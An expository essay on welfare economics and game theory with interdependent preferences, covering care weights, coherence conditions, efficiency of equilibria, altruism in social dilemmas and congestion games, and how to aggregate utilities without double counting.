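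A **P-matrix** is a matrix whose principal minors are all positive. A principal minor is the determinant of the matrix that remains when we keep only the rows and columns of some subgroup. The determinant is a single number that is zero exactly when a matrix has no inverse. For two people, the determinant of I − J is 1 − ab. We have to check subgroups because the determinant for the whole group can be positive even when some subgroups have negative ones. For example, if two separate couples all have weights of 1.2, each couple's determinant is −0.44, but the determinant for all four people is (−0.44)², or about 0.19.

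Heifetz and colleagues interpret the P-matrix condition as "non-explosive mutual affection". If everyone's utility shifts by some amount while their actions stay the same, and each person then recalculates, the condition guarantees that at least one person's recalculated change is smaller than their original shift or in the opposite direction. With weights of 1.2, a shift of +1 for both people makes each recalculate a gain of 1.2, so the condition fails. With weights of 3 and −1, the same shift raises Ana's utility by 3 but lowers Ben's by 1 because he resents her gain, so this shift is consistent with the condition.

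All of these conditions allow negative weights as well as positive ones, and the first three can differ only if somebody has a negative weight. Take again the pair with weights of 3 and −1, where Ana adores Ben and he dislikes her. If both have a base utility of 1, the solution is 1 for Ana and 0 for Ben, and each person's utility sensibly rises with their own base utility. But if Ana starts out thinking Ben is at 0.1, recalculating her utility and then his puts him at −0.3, and doing so again puts him at 0.9. The solution satisfies the P-matrix condition, even though Ana and Ben would never reach it by adjusting to each other in this way. Heifetz and colleagues call stability a plausible requirement, but they prove their main results without it. Stability seems necessary if the equations describe feelings that people adjust over time, but a consistent solution may be enough if they only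 describe what each person wants.

Simon and colleagues start by requiring only a non-zero determinant, the loosest condition, which admits the couple at −5. This doesn't worry them, because the usual ways of asking people about their preferences produce weights that add up to 1, which excludes such couples. Weights estimated from behaviour aren't guaranteed to add up to 1.

### Systems that are not linear

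A care weight needn't be constant. In one of Heifetz and colleagues' examples, a person's utility is x(1 − x) − 2xu₂, where x is her own action and u₂ is the other person's utility, so she becomes more spiteful as x increases. The weight can also change with the other person's utility, and then the equations can have several solutions even if no spiral occurs. Suppose Ana's utility is the square root of Ben's, and his is the square root of hers. Their utilities can both be 0 or both be 1. Two people who love each other might therefore both be happy or both be unhappy, and their actions alone don't determine which.

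For such systems, Ray and Vohra define coherence directly, by two requirements at every combination of actions. The first is uniqueness, which means that exactly one set of utilities satisfies all the equations. The second is boundedness, which means that if the largest utility, ignoring signs, is big enough, then the largest must be smaller after everyone recalculates. Neither requirement implies the other. For example, with weights of 2 there is a unique solution but no boundedness. They also require coherence in the rest of the group whenever some people's utilities are held fixed. They need both conditions for their theorem on the efficiency of equilibria, but they place no restriction on who loves or hates whom.

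Coherence can be hard to check, but either of two conditions is sufficient for it. One is that recalculating always brings any two guesses about everyone's utilities closer together by at least some fixed proportion. The other is that no chain of concern leads back to the person it started from and all the utility functions are bounded. The P-matrix condition guarantees less here than in the linear case, because it ensures that there is at most one solution but there may be none. Suppose Ana is always exactly as well off as Ben, while Ben is better off than Ana by e^(−u₁), where u₁ is Ana's utility. This amount shrinks as Ana does better but never reaches zero. The P-matrix condition holds everywhere, yet no pair of utilities satisfies both requirements.

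Heifetz and colleagues point out that some linear systems satisfy their condition but not Ray and Vohra's boundedness, including pairs like the one with weights of 2 and 0.25. That pair fails boundedness because a large utility for Ben gives Ana an even larger one, but it satisfies boundedness once a change of units turns the weights into 2/3 and 3/4. No change of units can do this for the pair with weights of 3 and −1, because their product is −3 in any units.

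### Caring only about base utilities

In the milder model, people weigh only one another's base utilities, so the definitions aren't circular. In matrix form it is u = f + Jf, which gives everyone's full utility directly, whatever the weights. David Bell and Ralph Keeney argued for this model in 2009. They objected that weighing full utilities counts the same enjoyment more than once. When a couple has dinner and she enjoys her meal, he is happier, which makes her happier, and so on. Simon and colleagues reply that we can solve for both utilities directly, without following the endless sequence. This shows that the repeated effects can add up to a finite number, but not that we ought to count them. Whether we count them matters more when a group adds up everyone's utility, because some people's base utilities may then count for more than others'.

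If a choice affects only two people and ab is below 1, Ana ranks outcomes the same way whether she puts the weight a on Ben's total utility or on his base utility. The two-person formula divides f + ag by 1 − ab, and dividing by a positive constant doesn't change the ranking. When ab is above 1, the constant is negative and dividing by it reverses the ranking, which is why the couple with weights of 1.2 seemed to lose when Ana gained.

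With a third person, the two models can lead to different choices. Suppose Chloe is staying at home and choosing where Ana and Ben will spend Saturday. She cares about Ben and is indifferent to Ana. Ben's base utility is higher at the workshop, so if Chloe cares only about his base utility, she sends him there for his own good, even though he would rather go to the park because Ana would enjoy it. If she cares about his full utility, she chooses the park. Simon and colleagues think that caring about full utility better respects what the other person wants, and in this example it does.

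They also show that in most cases we can convert a circular system into one that contains only base utilities. In Chloe's case, a weight of 0.4 on Ben's full utility becomes a weight of 0.5 on his base utility and 0.25 on Ana's. The base-utility model can therefore represent Chloe's preferences, but only with the right weights, which depend on how Ana and Ben feel about each other. If Ben stops caring about Ana, someone has to reduce Chloe's weight on Ana's base utility to zero and her weight on Ben's to 0.4, whereas the circular model accounts for the change automatically.

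However, people's concern for others does not always spread in this way. If Chloe disliked Ben and put a weight of −0.4 on his full utility, the circular model would give her a weight of −0.25 on Ana, just because Ben enjoys seeing Ana happy. If Ben hated Ana instead, Chloe would wish Ana well only because Ana's happiness would bother Ben. Some people do feel this way about their enemies' friends and enemies, but the base-utility model is more accurate for those who don't.

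## How people who care about one another play games

Ana's choice can affect Ben by changing how happy she is, which he cares about, or by changing what he gets himself. If choices affect others only through the chooser's happiness, selfish-looking behaviour is efficient, even among people who hate one another. Most group decisions also affect others directly, so the outcome depends on how much people care about one another, and caring more doesn't always improve it.

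### When every equilibrium is efficient

Ray and Vohra prove that every Nash equilibrium is Pareto optimal when players affect one another only through their utilities, the system of utilities is coherent, and each utility changes continuously with the others. This holds whether the players love one another, hate one another, or love some and hate others. The theorem also applies when utilities depend on one another for reasons other than the players' feelings. In one example, high profits make the public resent a group of firms and raise the risk of a penalty, so each firm's success hurts the rest. Even then, no other outcome would make every firm better off than it is in equilibrium.

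The linear case shows why. Suppose Ana and Ben spend an evening apart. Ana's choice x gives her a base utility of f(x), and Ben's choice y gives him g(y). With care weights a and b, Ana's solved utility is (f(x) + a g(y)) / (1 − ab), as in the last section, and Ben's has the same form. If ab is below 1, the denominator is positive, so Ana does best by making f(x) as large as possible, whatever Ben does. As Heifetz and colleagues note, every equilibrium here is therefore in dominant strategies. Ana also makes the same choice she would make if she didn't care about Ben, because she can affect him only through her own happiness. Suppose she cares about him with a weight of 3 and he dislikes her with a weight of −1. Giving up a unit of base utility would please Ben, but she has no reason to do it because it would lower her own full utility by a quarter of a unit.

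To see that the outcome is efficient, suppose that some other pair of actions made at least one of them better off and neither worse off. Write ΔU₁ and ΔU₂ for their gains in full utility. The changes in their base utilities would then be

Δf = ΔU₁ − a ΔU₂

Δg = ΔU₂ − b ΔU₁

Both base utilities are already at their maximum, so neither can increase. Therefore ΔU₁ is at most a ΔU₂, and ΔU₂ is at most b ΔU₁. If both weights are positive, ΔU₁ is at most ab ΔU₁, so ΔU₁ can't be positive when ab is below 1. If ΔU₁ is zero, ΔU₂ can't be positive either. If either weight is zero or negative, the person with that weight can't gain, so the other person can't gain either.

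For larger groups, Heifetz and colleagues use the fact that when we multiply a list of numbers, not all zero, by a P-matrix, at least one non-zero number keeps its sign. The changes in base utility equal I − J times the changes in full utility. If I − J is a P-matrix, any Pareto improvement must therefore raise somebody's base utility, but in equilibrium nobody's base utility can rise, so no Pareto improvement is possible.

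When utilities aren't linear, people's feelings can change what they do. In the example from the last section, a player's utility is x(1 − x) − 2xu₂, so she becomes more spiteful as x increases. If the other player is mildly sympathetic to her, she chooses an x of about 0.25, instead of the 0.5 she would choose if she had no feelings about him. Her action is no longer dominant, but Heifetz and colleagues show that it is locally dominant, meaning that small changes in the other player's action give her no reason to change hers. She responds only to how well off he is, and a small change in his action barely affects that because he is already at the peak of his own utility.

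Ray and Vohra's general proof begins with a similar observation. In a coherent game, a player gains by changing her action exactly when she would gain if everyone else's utility stayed the same. Suppose another combination of actions were a Pareto improvement on an equilibrium. If people took these new actions but calculated their utilities from the old utility levels, nobody's utility would exceed its old level. With two players, continuity and boundedness then imply that the new actions have a second set of consistent utilities besides the better one, which contradicts uniqueness. For larger groups, Ray and Vohra remove players step by step, so they need coherence in every subgroup.

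The result can fail without coherence. Suppose Hatfield and McCoy each put a weight of −2 on the other's utility. In equilibrium, both abstain from whiskey and get a utility of 0, although both would get ⅓ if each drank one unit.

Efficiency is also a weaker guarantee when players hate one another than when they love one another. If nobody hates anybody, each equilibrium gives every player the highest utility they could get from any combination of actions. With hatred, some players could do better at others' expense. In an example from Ray and Vohra, each of two players puts a weight of −0.5 on the other's utility, and both get a utility of 1 in equilibrium. If a planner forced one of them to act against his own interest, his utility would fall to 0.5 and the other's would rise to 1.25.

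### Gifts, cakes and markets

Kenneth Arrow found in 1981 that gifts among more than two people can be inefficient even when they care about one another, which seems to contradict the theorem. Suppose Ana and Ben each put a weight of 0.6 on Chloe's utility, and a dollar is worth one unit of base utility to anyone. If Ana alone gives Chloe a dollar, Ana loses 1 and gains 0.6. The same is true for Ben, so neither gives. But if both gave a dollar, each would lose 1 and gain 1.2, and Chloe would be two dollars richer.

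Heifetz and colleagues explain that a gift directly changes what the recipient has, so Chloe's base utility depends on other people's actions, which the theorem doesn't allow. Ana wants Chloe to have more money but would rather it came from Ben.

David Pearce found a similar inefficiency when people eat from one cake in turn. For example, suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe eat from a cake of 27 slices, in that order. Each person's base utility is the natural logarithm of the number of slices they eat. Ana puts a weight of 0.5 on each of the others' full utilities, Ben puts 0.5 on Chloe's, and all other weights are zero. Ben will eat two thirds of whatever Ana leaves. Knowing this, Ana eats 12 slices, leaving 10 for Ben and 5 for Chloe.

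All three would prefer 11, 10 and 6. Ana would give up a slice if Chloe got all of it, but Ben would eat most of it, so the sacrifice isn't worth it to her. Heifetz and colleagues point out that each person's choice limits what later people can choose. We could formally let Chloe try to eat any amount and give her a terrible utility if she tried to eat more than was left, but her utility would then depend on what Ana and Ben had eaten.

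Markets can also leave people who care about one another worse off than they could be. In an example that Heifetz and colleagues adapt from Bergstrom, Romeo puts a weight of 2 on Juliet's utility and she puts a weight of 0.25 on his. Each has one portion of spaghetti, which they can trade for money but can't give away. They don't trade, and leaving aside their money, Romeo's utility is 6 and Juliet's is 2.5. Both would be better off if Romeo had 0.29 portions and Juliet had 1.71, which would raise his utility to about 6.31 and hers to about 2.88. These two figures are slightly higher than the published ones.

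In their 2026 revision, Heifetz and colleagues give a condition that rules this out for linear care weights. The market outcome is efficient if a small rise in any one person's utility is always worth less, in money, to all the others together than to that person. Romeo fails this test because he values Juliet's happiness twice as much as she does.

### The prisoner's dilemma with care weights

In a prisoner's dilemma, the other player's action directly changes what I get. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. If each puts a care weight a on the other's payoff, a player's full utility is

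| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 + 3a | 5a |
| Defect | 5 | 1 + a |

Against a defector, cooperating is better if 5a is above 1 + a, which means a above 1/4. Against a cooperator, it is better if 3 + 3a is above 5, which means a above 2/3. There are therefore three cases:

- Below 1/4, both players defect.
- Between 1/4 and 2/3, each wants to do the opposite of the other. This is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each would rather the other swerved.
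- Above 2/3, both players cooperate.

When the weight a is between 1/4 and 2/3, the game has three equilibria. In two of them, one player cooperates and gets nothing while the other defects and gets 5. In the third, each player cooperates with probability (4a − 1)/(1 + a). At a weight of 0.5, this probability is two thirds and each player's average payoff is about 2.56.

When two people give each other different weights, one can end up cooperating while the other defects. For example, if Ana's weight on Ben is 0.5 and his weight on her is 0, she cooperates and he defects. A person might therefore do better by sending a delegate who cares less about the other player than she does.

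These thresholds are the same whether the players care about each other's payoffs or full utilities, because the two models give the same rankings for two people when ab is below 1. The theorem fails here because of the direct effect of defection. Ray and Vohra show that we can disguise the game as one in which only utilities matter. With these payoffs, we can write a cooperator's utility as 7.5 minus 1.5 times the other player's, and a defector's as 5 minus 4 times the other player's. These formulas reproduce every outcome when the players don't care about each other. But the product of the two weights is 2.25 if both cooperate, 6 if only one does and 16 if neither does, so the system isn't coherent. Ray and Vohra prove that every continuous disguise of a game with an inefficient equilibrium fails in this way, either for the whole group or for a subgroup.

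Real people's care weights can also depend on who is ahead. The strongly altruistic students in the Zurich experiment had a weight of 0.86 on someone poorer and 0.19 on someone richer. If such a student defected against a cooperator, she would gain 2 and the other would lose 3. She counts that loss as 2.58 (0.86 × 3), so she should cooperate. If she cooperated with a defector, she would lose 1 and the other would gain 4. She counts that gain as only 0.76 (0.19 × 4), so she should defect. Two such students could therefore settle on either mutual cooperation or mutual defection. The moderately altruistic half of the sample should always defect. These predictions are based on how the students divided money, and reciprocity could change them.

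### When more altruism lowers everyone's payoff

In the dilemma above, higher care weights never reduce the total payoff if we ignore equilibria with randomization, but in some games they do. In *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*, Milchtaich (2012) studies how people's own payoffs, not counting their concern for others, change when everyone in a group puts the same weight on everyone else's payoff and that weight rises.

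His main example has two firms that sell the same product. Each chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. With the demand he assumes, a firm wants to produce more when its rival does, and there are two equilibria, one with low output and high profits and one with high output and low profits. If the firms begin to care slightly about each other's profits, each wants to produce less for any given output of its rival. Output then falls and profits rise in the low-output equilibrium, but output rises and profits fall in the high-output equilibrium.

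The difference comes from how strongly the firms respond to each other. Near the high-output equilibrium, if its rival produces one more unit, a firm adds more than one. So when both firms want to produce a little less at the old level, their plans match again only at a higher level, where each firm's desired output has risen to match its rival's output.

A prisoner's dilemma shows the same effect more simply if mutual cooperation gives each player 4 and mutual defection gives each player 2, with the other payoffs unchanged. For care weights a between 1/4 and 2/3, each player wants to do what the other does. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are then both equilibria, and there is a third in which each player cooperates with probability (2 − 3a)/(1 + a). When a rises from 0.3 to 0.5, this probability falls from 85% to 33%, and the average payoff falls from about 3.56 to 2.44. A more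 caring player is more inclined to cooperate, so she is indifferent between her two actions only if the other defects more often.

However, players are unlikely to stay in this equilibrium, because if one of them becomes slightly more likely to cooperate, the other strictly prefers to cooperate too. A player will cooperate only if she believes the other will do so with at least the equilibrium probability, so mutual cooperation becomes easier to reach as this probability falls.

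Milchtaich proves a general version of this point for symmetric games. He calls a strategy stable if players who switch one by one to any nearby strategy lose on average, and definitely unstable if they gain on average. If the equilibrium moves smoothly as everyone's care weight rises, and the strategy stays stable, payoffs can't fall. If the strategy is definitely unstable, payoffs fall as the weight rises.

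A game's only equilibrium may be unstable. One of his variants of rock-paper-scissors has a single equilibrium for any weight between −1 and 0.5. Each player loses 0.411 on average if both are selfish, but 0.437 if both have a weight of 0.4. His result also depends on this definition of stability. Under replicator dynamics, a standard model in which more successful strategies spread through a population, even a stable equilibrium can get worse for everyone as altruism increases.

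Care within a group can raise that group's total without being good for everyone affected. Milchtaich shows that when two identical firms care about each other, this can't reduce their profits if each additional unit of total output adds less to their combined revenue than the unit before. But higher profits here come from lower output and higher prices, which hurt the firms' customers.

### The price of anarchy

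Computer scientists measure the damage done by uncoordinated choices with the price of anarchy. For payoffs, this is the best possible total divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. For costs, it is the total in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total. In both cases, 1 is ideal. In the first prisoner's dilemma, which uses payoffs, the price of anarchy when players don't randomize is 3 for care weights below 1/4, 1.2 for weights between 1/4 and 2/3, and 1 above that.

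Much of this research concerns linear congestion games, in which people choose roads or other resources and the delay on each road rises linearly with the number of users. Earlier proofs cited in *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (2013) show that the worst possible ratio is 5/2 if everyone is selfish. Altruists can do worse than selfish players.

Suppose the time to drive each of two roads, A and B, is one minute multiplied by the number of drivers on it. Ana can take A, or take B and then a private lane. Ben can take B, or take A and then another private lane. Each lane takes 1.9 minutes. The best outcome is for Ana to take A and Ben to take B, for a total travel time of 2 minutes.

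Now suppose both take their longer routes, which take 2.9 minutes each. Ana could switch to A and save 0.9 minutes, but she would delay Ben by one minute. If her care weight is above 0.9, she stays, and Ben stays for the same reason. Their total is then 5.8 minutes, 2.9 times the minimum. Selfish drivers would switch and end up on the best routes. Ioannis Caragiannis and co-authors showed in 2010 that the largest such ratio across all linear congestion games rises with altruism, reaching 3 when everyone has a care weight of 1.

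Altruism does help in simpler networks. In *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011), Po-An Chen, Bart de Keijzer, David Kempe and Guido Schäfer study games in which everyone picks one road from the same list. Suppose a fraction α of the players care only about the total delay and the rest are selfish. The price of anarchy is then at most

(4 − 2α) / (3 − α)

This ratio is 4/3 if everyone is selfish, 1.2 if half are altruists and 1 if all are. Altruism also helps when there are so many drivers that each has a negligible effect on traffic. These ratios describe the worst case, so they don't measure how often altruists get stuck. Ana and Ben could escape by agreeing to switch together, which a group can do if it has a way to make joint decisions.

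### Learning agents with social preferences

The theory describes equilibria but not how players reach them. In 2018, Edward Hughes and co-authors studied this with simulated agents that learn by trial and error. They gave some agents a dislike of inequality based on Fehr and Schmidt's model. In one game, apples grow only if some agents spend time cleaning a river. In another, apples grow back more slowly where agents have picked too many.

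Agents that disliked being ahead improved cooperation in the river game. In the harvesting game, agents that disliked being behind helped by punishing those who took too much. The harm from overpicking appears long after the act, which makes it hard to learn from. Disliking inequality helped partly by giving agents a much earlier signal.

*Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2025), by Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi, applies the same approach to language models. They trained a model on repeated prisoner's dilemmas and, in one version, rewarded it with the sum of both players' payoffs, which amounts to a care weight of 1. They found that this kind of training could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy, and that some of the strategies it learned carried over to other simple games. A weight of 1 is well above the 2/3 needed for cooperation in the first dilemma. In a single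 round of that game, an agent that fully adopted this reward would cooperate even with a player who was certain to defect, and would get nothing.

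## Adding up welfare without counting anyone twice

An agent rewarded with the sum of both players' payoffs, like the one Tennant and colleagues trained, treats the good of the group as a total. Economists and utilitarian philosophers often do the same. But when people care about one another, we can add up either their base utilities or their full utilities, and which option has the highest total can depend on which we add up.

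### Harsanyi's theorem

John Harsanyi published the best-known argument for adding up utilities in 1955 and restated it in an essay reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982).

Harsanyi assumes that each person has consistent preferences over lotteries as well as over certain outcomes. We can then choose their utilities so that a lottery is worth the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by probability. He also assumes that the group's ranking is consistent in the same way, and that it respects unanimity: if somebody prefers A to B and nobody prefers B to A, the group ranks A above B. He proves that the group's utility must then be

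W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ

with every weight positive.

The proof starts from the premise that if every member is indifferent between two lotteries, the group should be too. The group's utility can therefore depend only on the members' utilities. A coin toss between two outcomes gives each member the average of their utilities for those outcomes, and it must likewise give the group the average of its own two utilities. Only a weighted sum has this property, apart from an added constant that doesn't affect the ranking. Unanimity then makes the weights positive, and if the group also treats everyone's utility symmetrically, the weights are equal.

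The theorem holds for base utilities or full utilities, depending on which preferences we start from. Harsanyi started from people's personal preferences. He remarked that most people's preferences are not completely selfish, because they give extra weight to family and friends, so his utilities are full utilities.

In the Saturday outing example, suppose again that Ben puts a care weight of 0.5 on Ana and that nobody else cares about anyone. The base utilities add up to 8 for the park and 9 for the workshop. Ben's full utility is 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 5 at the park and 4 at the workshop, so the full utilities add up to 11 for the park and 9 for the workshop. The group's choice changes from the workshop to the park because Ana now counts 1.5 times, once through her own utility and half a time through Ben's.

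Unanimity doesn't require this result, since the weights only have to be positive. If we give Ana's full utility a weight of 0.5 and the others' a weight of 1, the totals are 8 and 9 again. The disagreement is about Harsanyi's symmetry assumption, specifically whether equal treatment means equal weights on full utilities or on base utilities.

### Effective weights

Ana's effective weight is the sum of her column in the matrix (I − J)⁻¹, which is the total rise in everyone's full utilities when her base utility rises by one unit. We can also find effective weights without inverting a matrix, from

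eⱼ = 1 + Σ wᵢⱼ eᵢ

where eⱼ is person j's effective weight and wᵢⱼ is i's care weight on j's full utility. Each person counts once in their own right, and counts for more if others care about them. A carer adds more to this if other people care about the carer.

If Ana puts a weight of 0.4 on Ben's utility in return, her effective weight is 1.875 and his is 1.75, while Chloe's is still 1. The totals are then 14.75 for the park and 12 for the workshop.

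Counting people more than once does no harm if everyone receives the same amount of care. If three friends each put 0.3 on one another's full utilities, each has an effective weight of 2.5, and the group ranks options exactly as it would by base utilities. When some people receive more care than others, the ranking can change, because popular people count for more and someone like Chloe, whom nobody in the group cares about, counts for least. Adding up full utilities also fails when the system has no sensible solution, even if everyone receives the same care. In the couple with weights of 1.2, each person's effective weight is −5, so an increase in either person's base utility lowers the total.

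To count everyone's base utility once, the group must weight person j's full utility by 1 − Σ wᵢⱼ, which is one minus the total care that others direct at j. For Ana this is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, the weight that restored the totals of 8 and 9.

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) lists the equally weighted sum of everyone's utilities as a possible benchmark for an AI system that serves a whole society, and notes that most people care about others' well-being. A developer who estimated those utilities from people's choices would be adding up full utilities, which include concern for others, so the system would favour people whom many others care about.

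### Five siblings

Primus, Secundus, Tertius, Quartus and Quintus are siblings. Each puts a weight of 0.1 on each of the others' full utilities, except Primus, who puts 0.2 on each. Write p for Primus's effective weight and s for the effective weight of each of the others. Then

p = 1 + 0.4s

s = 1 + 0.2p + 0.3s

The solution is a weight of about 1.77 for Primus and 1.94 for each of the others, so Primus, the most caring sibling, counts 8% less than the rest. If Primus cared about nobody, the weights would be 1.57 for him and 1.43 for the others, so he would count 10% more than they would.

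One reply is that this result is right. When one of the other siblings gains a unit of base utility, Primus's full utility rises by 0.32 and each remaining sibling's rises by 0.18. When Primus gains the unit, the full utility of each of the others rises by only 0.16. On this view, a group that wants to satisfy people's preferences as much as possible should favour the others, because Primus is partly satisfied by their gains.

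The arithmetic is right, but Primus would much rather have the unit himself, which raises his full utility by 1.13. He can fairly complain that he would have more influence on the group if he were selfish. That gives people a reason to hide their concern for others, or to avoid developing it. Defenders of the sum answer that such incentives matter for designing a procedure but don't show that the sum is a bad measure of what people want. That answer works if the group already knows everyone's utilities, but it is less convincing if the group has to ask people to report them.

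Another suggestion is that siblings should weigh only one another's base utilities. This changes how each sibling treats Primus. When they weigh full utilities, Secundus puts slightly more total weight on Tertius's base utility than on Primus's, because Primus cares more about Tertius than Tertius cares about Primus. When they weigh only base utilities, Secundus gives the two equal weight. But if the group then adds up the resulting utilities, the sum counts Primus's base utility 1.4 times and each of the others' 1.5 times, so the suggestion doesn't fix the total.

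### Which preferences should count

Those who would count every preference argue from respect for what people want. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) quotes Ernst Fehr and Gary Charness, who argue that it makes little sense to compute optimal policies as if people cared only about their own consumption when experiments show that they don't. Harsanyi held that a person's own wants are the final test of what is good for that person.

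In 1977, Ronald Dworkin objected on grounds of equality to counting external preferences, his term for preferences about what other people should get. He thought that counting them violates the utilitarian principle that each person counts for one. Suppose a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and many people who never swim want the pool because they admire swimmers. Each swimmer then benefits from her own preference and from those of her admirers. A defender of counting external preferences can reply that the admirers do want the pool, and that ignoring this misrepresents what they want. The group could also keep these preferences and adjust the weights, as we did for Ana, but it would then need to know how much everybody cares about everybody else.

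Counting only base utilities removes the advantage of being admired, but critics say it puts altruists at a disadvantage instead. If Mahatma Gandhi cares about others and the serial killer Ted Bundy cares only about himself, leaving out concern for others discards many of Gandhi's preferences, including the most admirable ones, and none of Bundy's.

This objection is weaker than it looks. Let G and B be Gandhi's and Bundy's base utilities, and suppose that Gandhi cares about Bundy as much as about himself, while Bundy cares only about himself. Gandhi's full utility is then G + B, and Bundy's is B. The sum of base utilities is also G + B, so a group that maximizes it does exactly what Gandhi wants. The sum of full utilities is G + 2B, which counts Bundy twice. Suppose one option gives Gandhi 3 and Bundy 0, while another gives Gandhi 0 and Bundy 2. Gandhi prefers the first option, which also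 has the higher sum of base utilities, 3 to 2. But the second has the higher sum of full utilities, 4 to 3, so a group that maximizes full utilities would choose the option Gandhi likes less.

However, this works only if Gandhi wants for Bundy what Bundy wants for himself. If Gandhi hopes Bundy will find spiritual salvation, and Bundy has no interest in it, no one's base utility includes that hope, so the group ignores it. It is also unclear which preferences are "base". They might be the ones that concern only Gandhi's own life, or the ones he had before he became an altruist, and these may differ.

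*Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (Mori, 2026) gives a principled reason to ignore such hopes. Mori supposes that each person's utility is the sum of a part that depends on their own outcome and a part that depends on everyone else's. Individual sovereignty requires the group to follow a person's preference when two options differ only in what happens to that person. Mori proves that if the group also has consistent preferences over lotteries, its utility must be a weighted sum of the parts that concern people's own outcomes, with positive weights, so concern for others can affect the group's choices only through the weights.

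Ana's and Ben's full utilities reduce to weighted sums of base utilities, so a group that counts Ana 1.5 times still respects sovereignty. Mori's result excludes Gandhi's hope for Bundy, but it doesn't determine whether Ana should count once or 1.5 times.

Mori proposes choosing the weights by asking how much each person values Ana's interests relative to Ben's, and taking the geometric mean of these ratios over the whole group. We don't have to choose a scale first, because if we doubled Ana's base utilities, everyone's weight on them would halve and the group's ranking would stay the same. But the method requires everyone to care at least a little about everyone else. It also lowers Primus's relative weight. With the siblings' solved utilities, his weight is about 0.83 times that of each of the others, compared with 0.92 times when we add up full utilities.

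A more serious problem is that the sum of base utilities can conflict with unanimity even when everyone is kind. Suppose Ana and Ben each put a weight of 0.6 on Chloe's full utility, as in Arrow's problem about gifts. A project takes one unit of base utility from each of them and gives Chloe 1.9 units. Ana and Ben each gain 0.6 × 1.9 − 1 = 0.14 in full utility, so all three want the project, but the sum of base utilities falls by 0.1. This can happen only when the weights others put on one person's full utility add up to more than 1, which makes the weight we need on that person's full utility, 1 − Σ wᵢⱼ, negative. This could easily be true of a child with several devoted relatives. The group could make an exception for unanimous choices, but its ranking might then contain a cycle, with A above B, B above C and C above A.

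Mori contrasts the sovereignty theorem with a 2026 result by Eden and Piacquadio, in which people care about their own consumption and also about how consumption is spread across society, on which they may disagree. If the group's welfare measure rises whenever anyone's full utility rises, the measure depends almost entirely on people's views about the whole distribution and hardly at all on their preferences about their own consumption. A group that follows full preferences can therefore neglect what people want for themselves. To defer to people about their own lives, a group must override some of their other wishes.

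In the essay that restates his theorem, Harsanyi took a middle course, counting benevolent preferences but excluding those based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice, even if they would survive full information and careful thought. He argued that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards others, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another. He excluded only the hostile part of a malicious person's personality from the moral community, not the whole person. Excluding hostile preferences also avoids some of their conflicts with unanimity.

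But friends then add to a person's influence, while enemies don't subtract from it. Suppose Ben still gives Ana a weight of 0.5, and Chloe envies her with a weight of −0.5. If we count everything, these weights cancel, Ana's effective weight is 1 and the workshop wins by 9 to 8. If we remove Chloe's envy, Ana's effective weight is 1.5 and the park wins by 11 to 9. Harsanyi could reply that morality should favour goodwill over malice. That is a reason to ignore Chloe's envy, but it doesn't explain why Ana should count for more than Chloe because Ana has an admirer.

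It is also hard to decide which preferences are hostile. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, people who dislike being behind put the same negative weight on the payoffs of those ahead of them, whether they are envious or think the distribution is unfair. Harsanyi acknowledged that moral philosophy still lacked a satisfactory theory of which interests are legitimate.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng would ignore both kindness and malice where they make a person's preferences differ from their welfare. If Ana's happiness makes Ben happy, his happiness counts as part of his welfare. If he wants her to be happy but feels no better for it, only her happiness counts. This removes some double counting, but not the part that comes from Ben's enjoyment.

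**Filtering external preferences.** Dworkin's proposal excludes both friendly and hostile external preferences. People can't always separate these from their personal preferences. A parent who wants a better school may want it both for her child and for her own peace of mind, and a ballot doesn't distinguish the two motives. Dworkin accepted this and argued that society needs individual rights to block decisions that external preferences probably determined.

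Robert Goodin thought it better to filter people's preferences before adding them up, which he called "laundering preferences", than to overrule the result afterwards. The obvious objection is that whoever runs the filter gains power over everyone else. One reply is that people often wish they didn't have some of their preferences, so the filter can rely on standards they already accept. This is a good reply if a person is ashamed of his envy, but it doesn't help if he is proud of it.

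A group can count a preference without giving it full weight. Sen and Williams point out that we can require somebody to want a thing before it counts as valuable, without measuring its value by how strongly people want it. A group could then give external preferences less weight than personal ones. They also note the awkward result that something could be highly valuable when only one person wants it, and only slightly, but become worthless if that person stopped wanting it.

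### Costs, benefits and a larger apartment

Governments face a version of this problem when they ask people what they would pay for cleaner air or safer roads. *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society* (Bergstrom, 2004) illustrates it with Alice and Bob, who live together, keep separate budgets and are fond of each other. For an extra $250 a month, they can rent a larger apartment with a study for her and a lounge for him. Each would pay $100 a month for their own room and $50 for the other to have theirs. The benefits total $300 if we include what they would pay for each other's rooms, so they should move, but only $200 if we don't, in which case they should stay.

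Suppose they move and split the extra rent. Each pays $125 for a room worth $100 to them, so each is $25 worse off. Each also cares half as much about the other's loss as about their own, which adds $12.50. Each is therefore $37.50 worse off, although the benefits appeared to exceed the cost.

The mistake was to count Alice's pleasure in Bob's lounge without counting her regret that he has to pay for it. If we count both, altruism multiplies the private benefits of $200 and the private costs of $250 by 1.5, to $300 and $375, so the costs still exceed the benefits. Alice will say $150 if an analyst asks what she would pay for the apartment, but $100 if he asks what she would pay on the understanding that Bob pays the same.

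The error can be large. In a survey in Greensboro, North Carolina, Viscusi, Magat and Forrest found that people would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as to reduce it for themselves alone. To avoid this error, Per-Olov Johansson proposed asking people what they would pay if everyone else paid exactly what the project was worth to them privately. Nobody else would then gain or lose, so a respondent who cares about others' overall well-being would have no reason to add anything for them.

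Some evidence suggests that people do think about others' costs when a survey reminds them of those costs. Gyrd-Hansen, Kjær and Nielsen (2016), in *The value of mortality risk reductions*, varied whether respondents to a choice experiment would face individual taxes or a uniform one. Respondents offered less for safety under the uniform tax, perhaps because they didn't want to make other people pay more than the extra safety was worth to those people.

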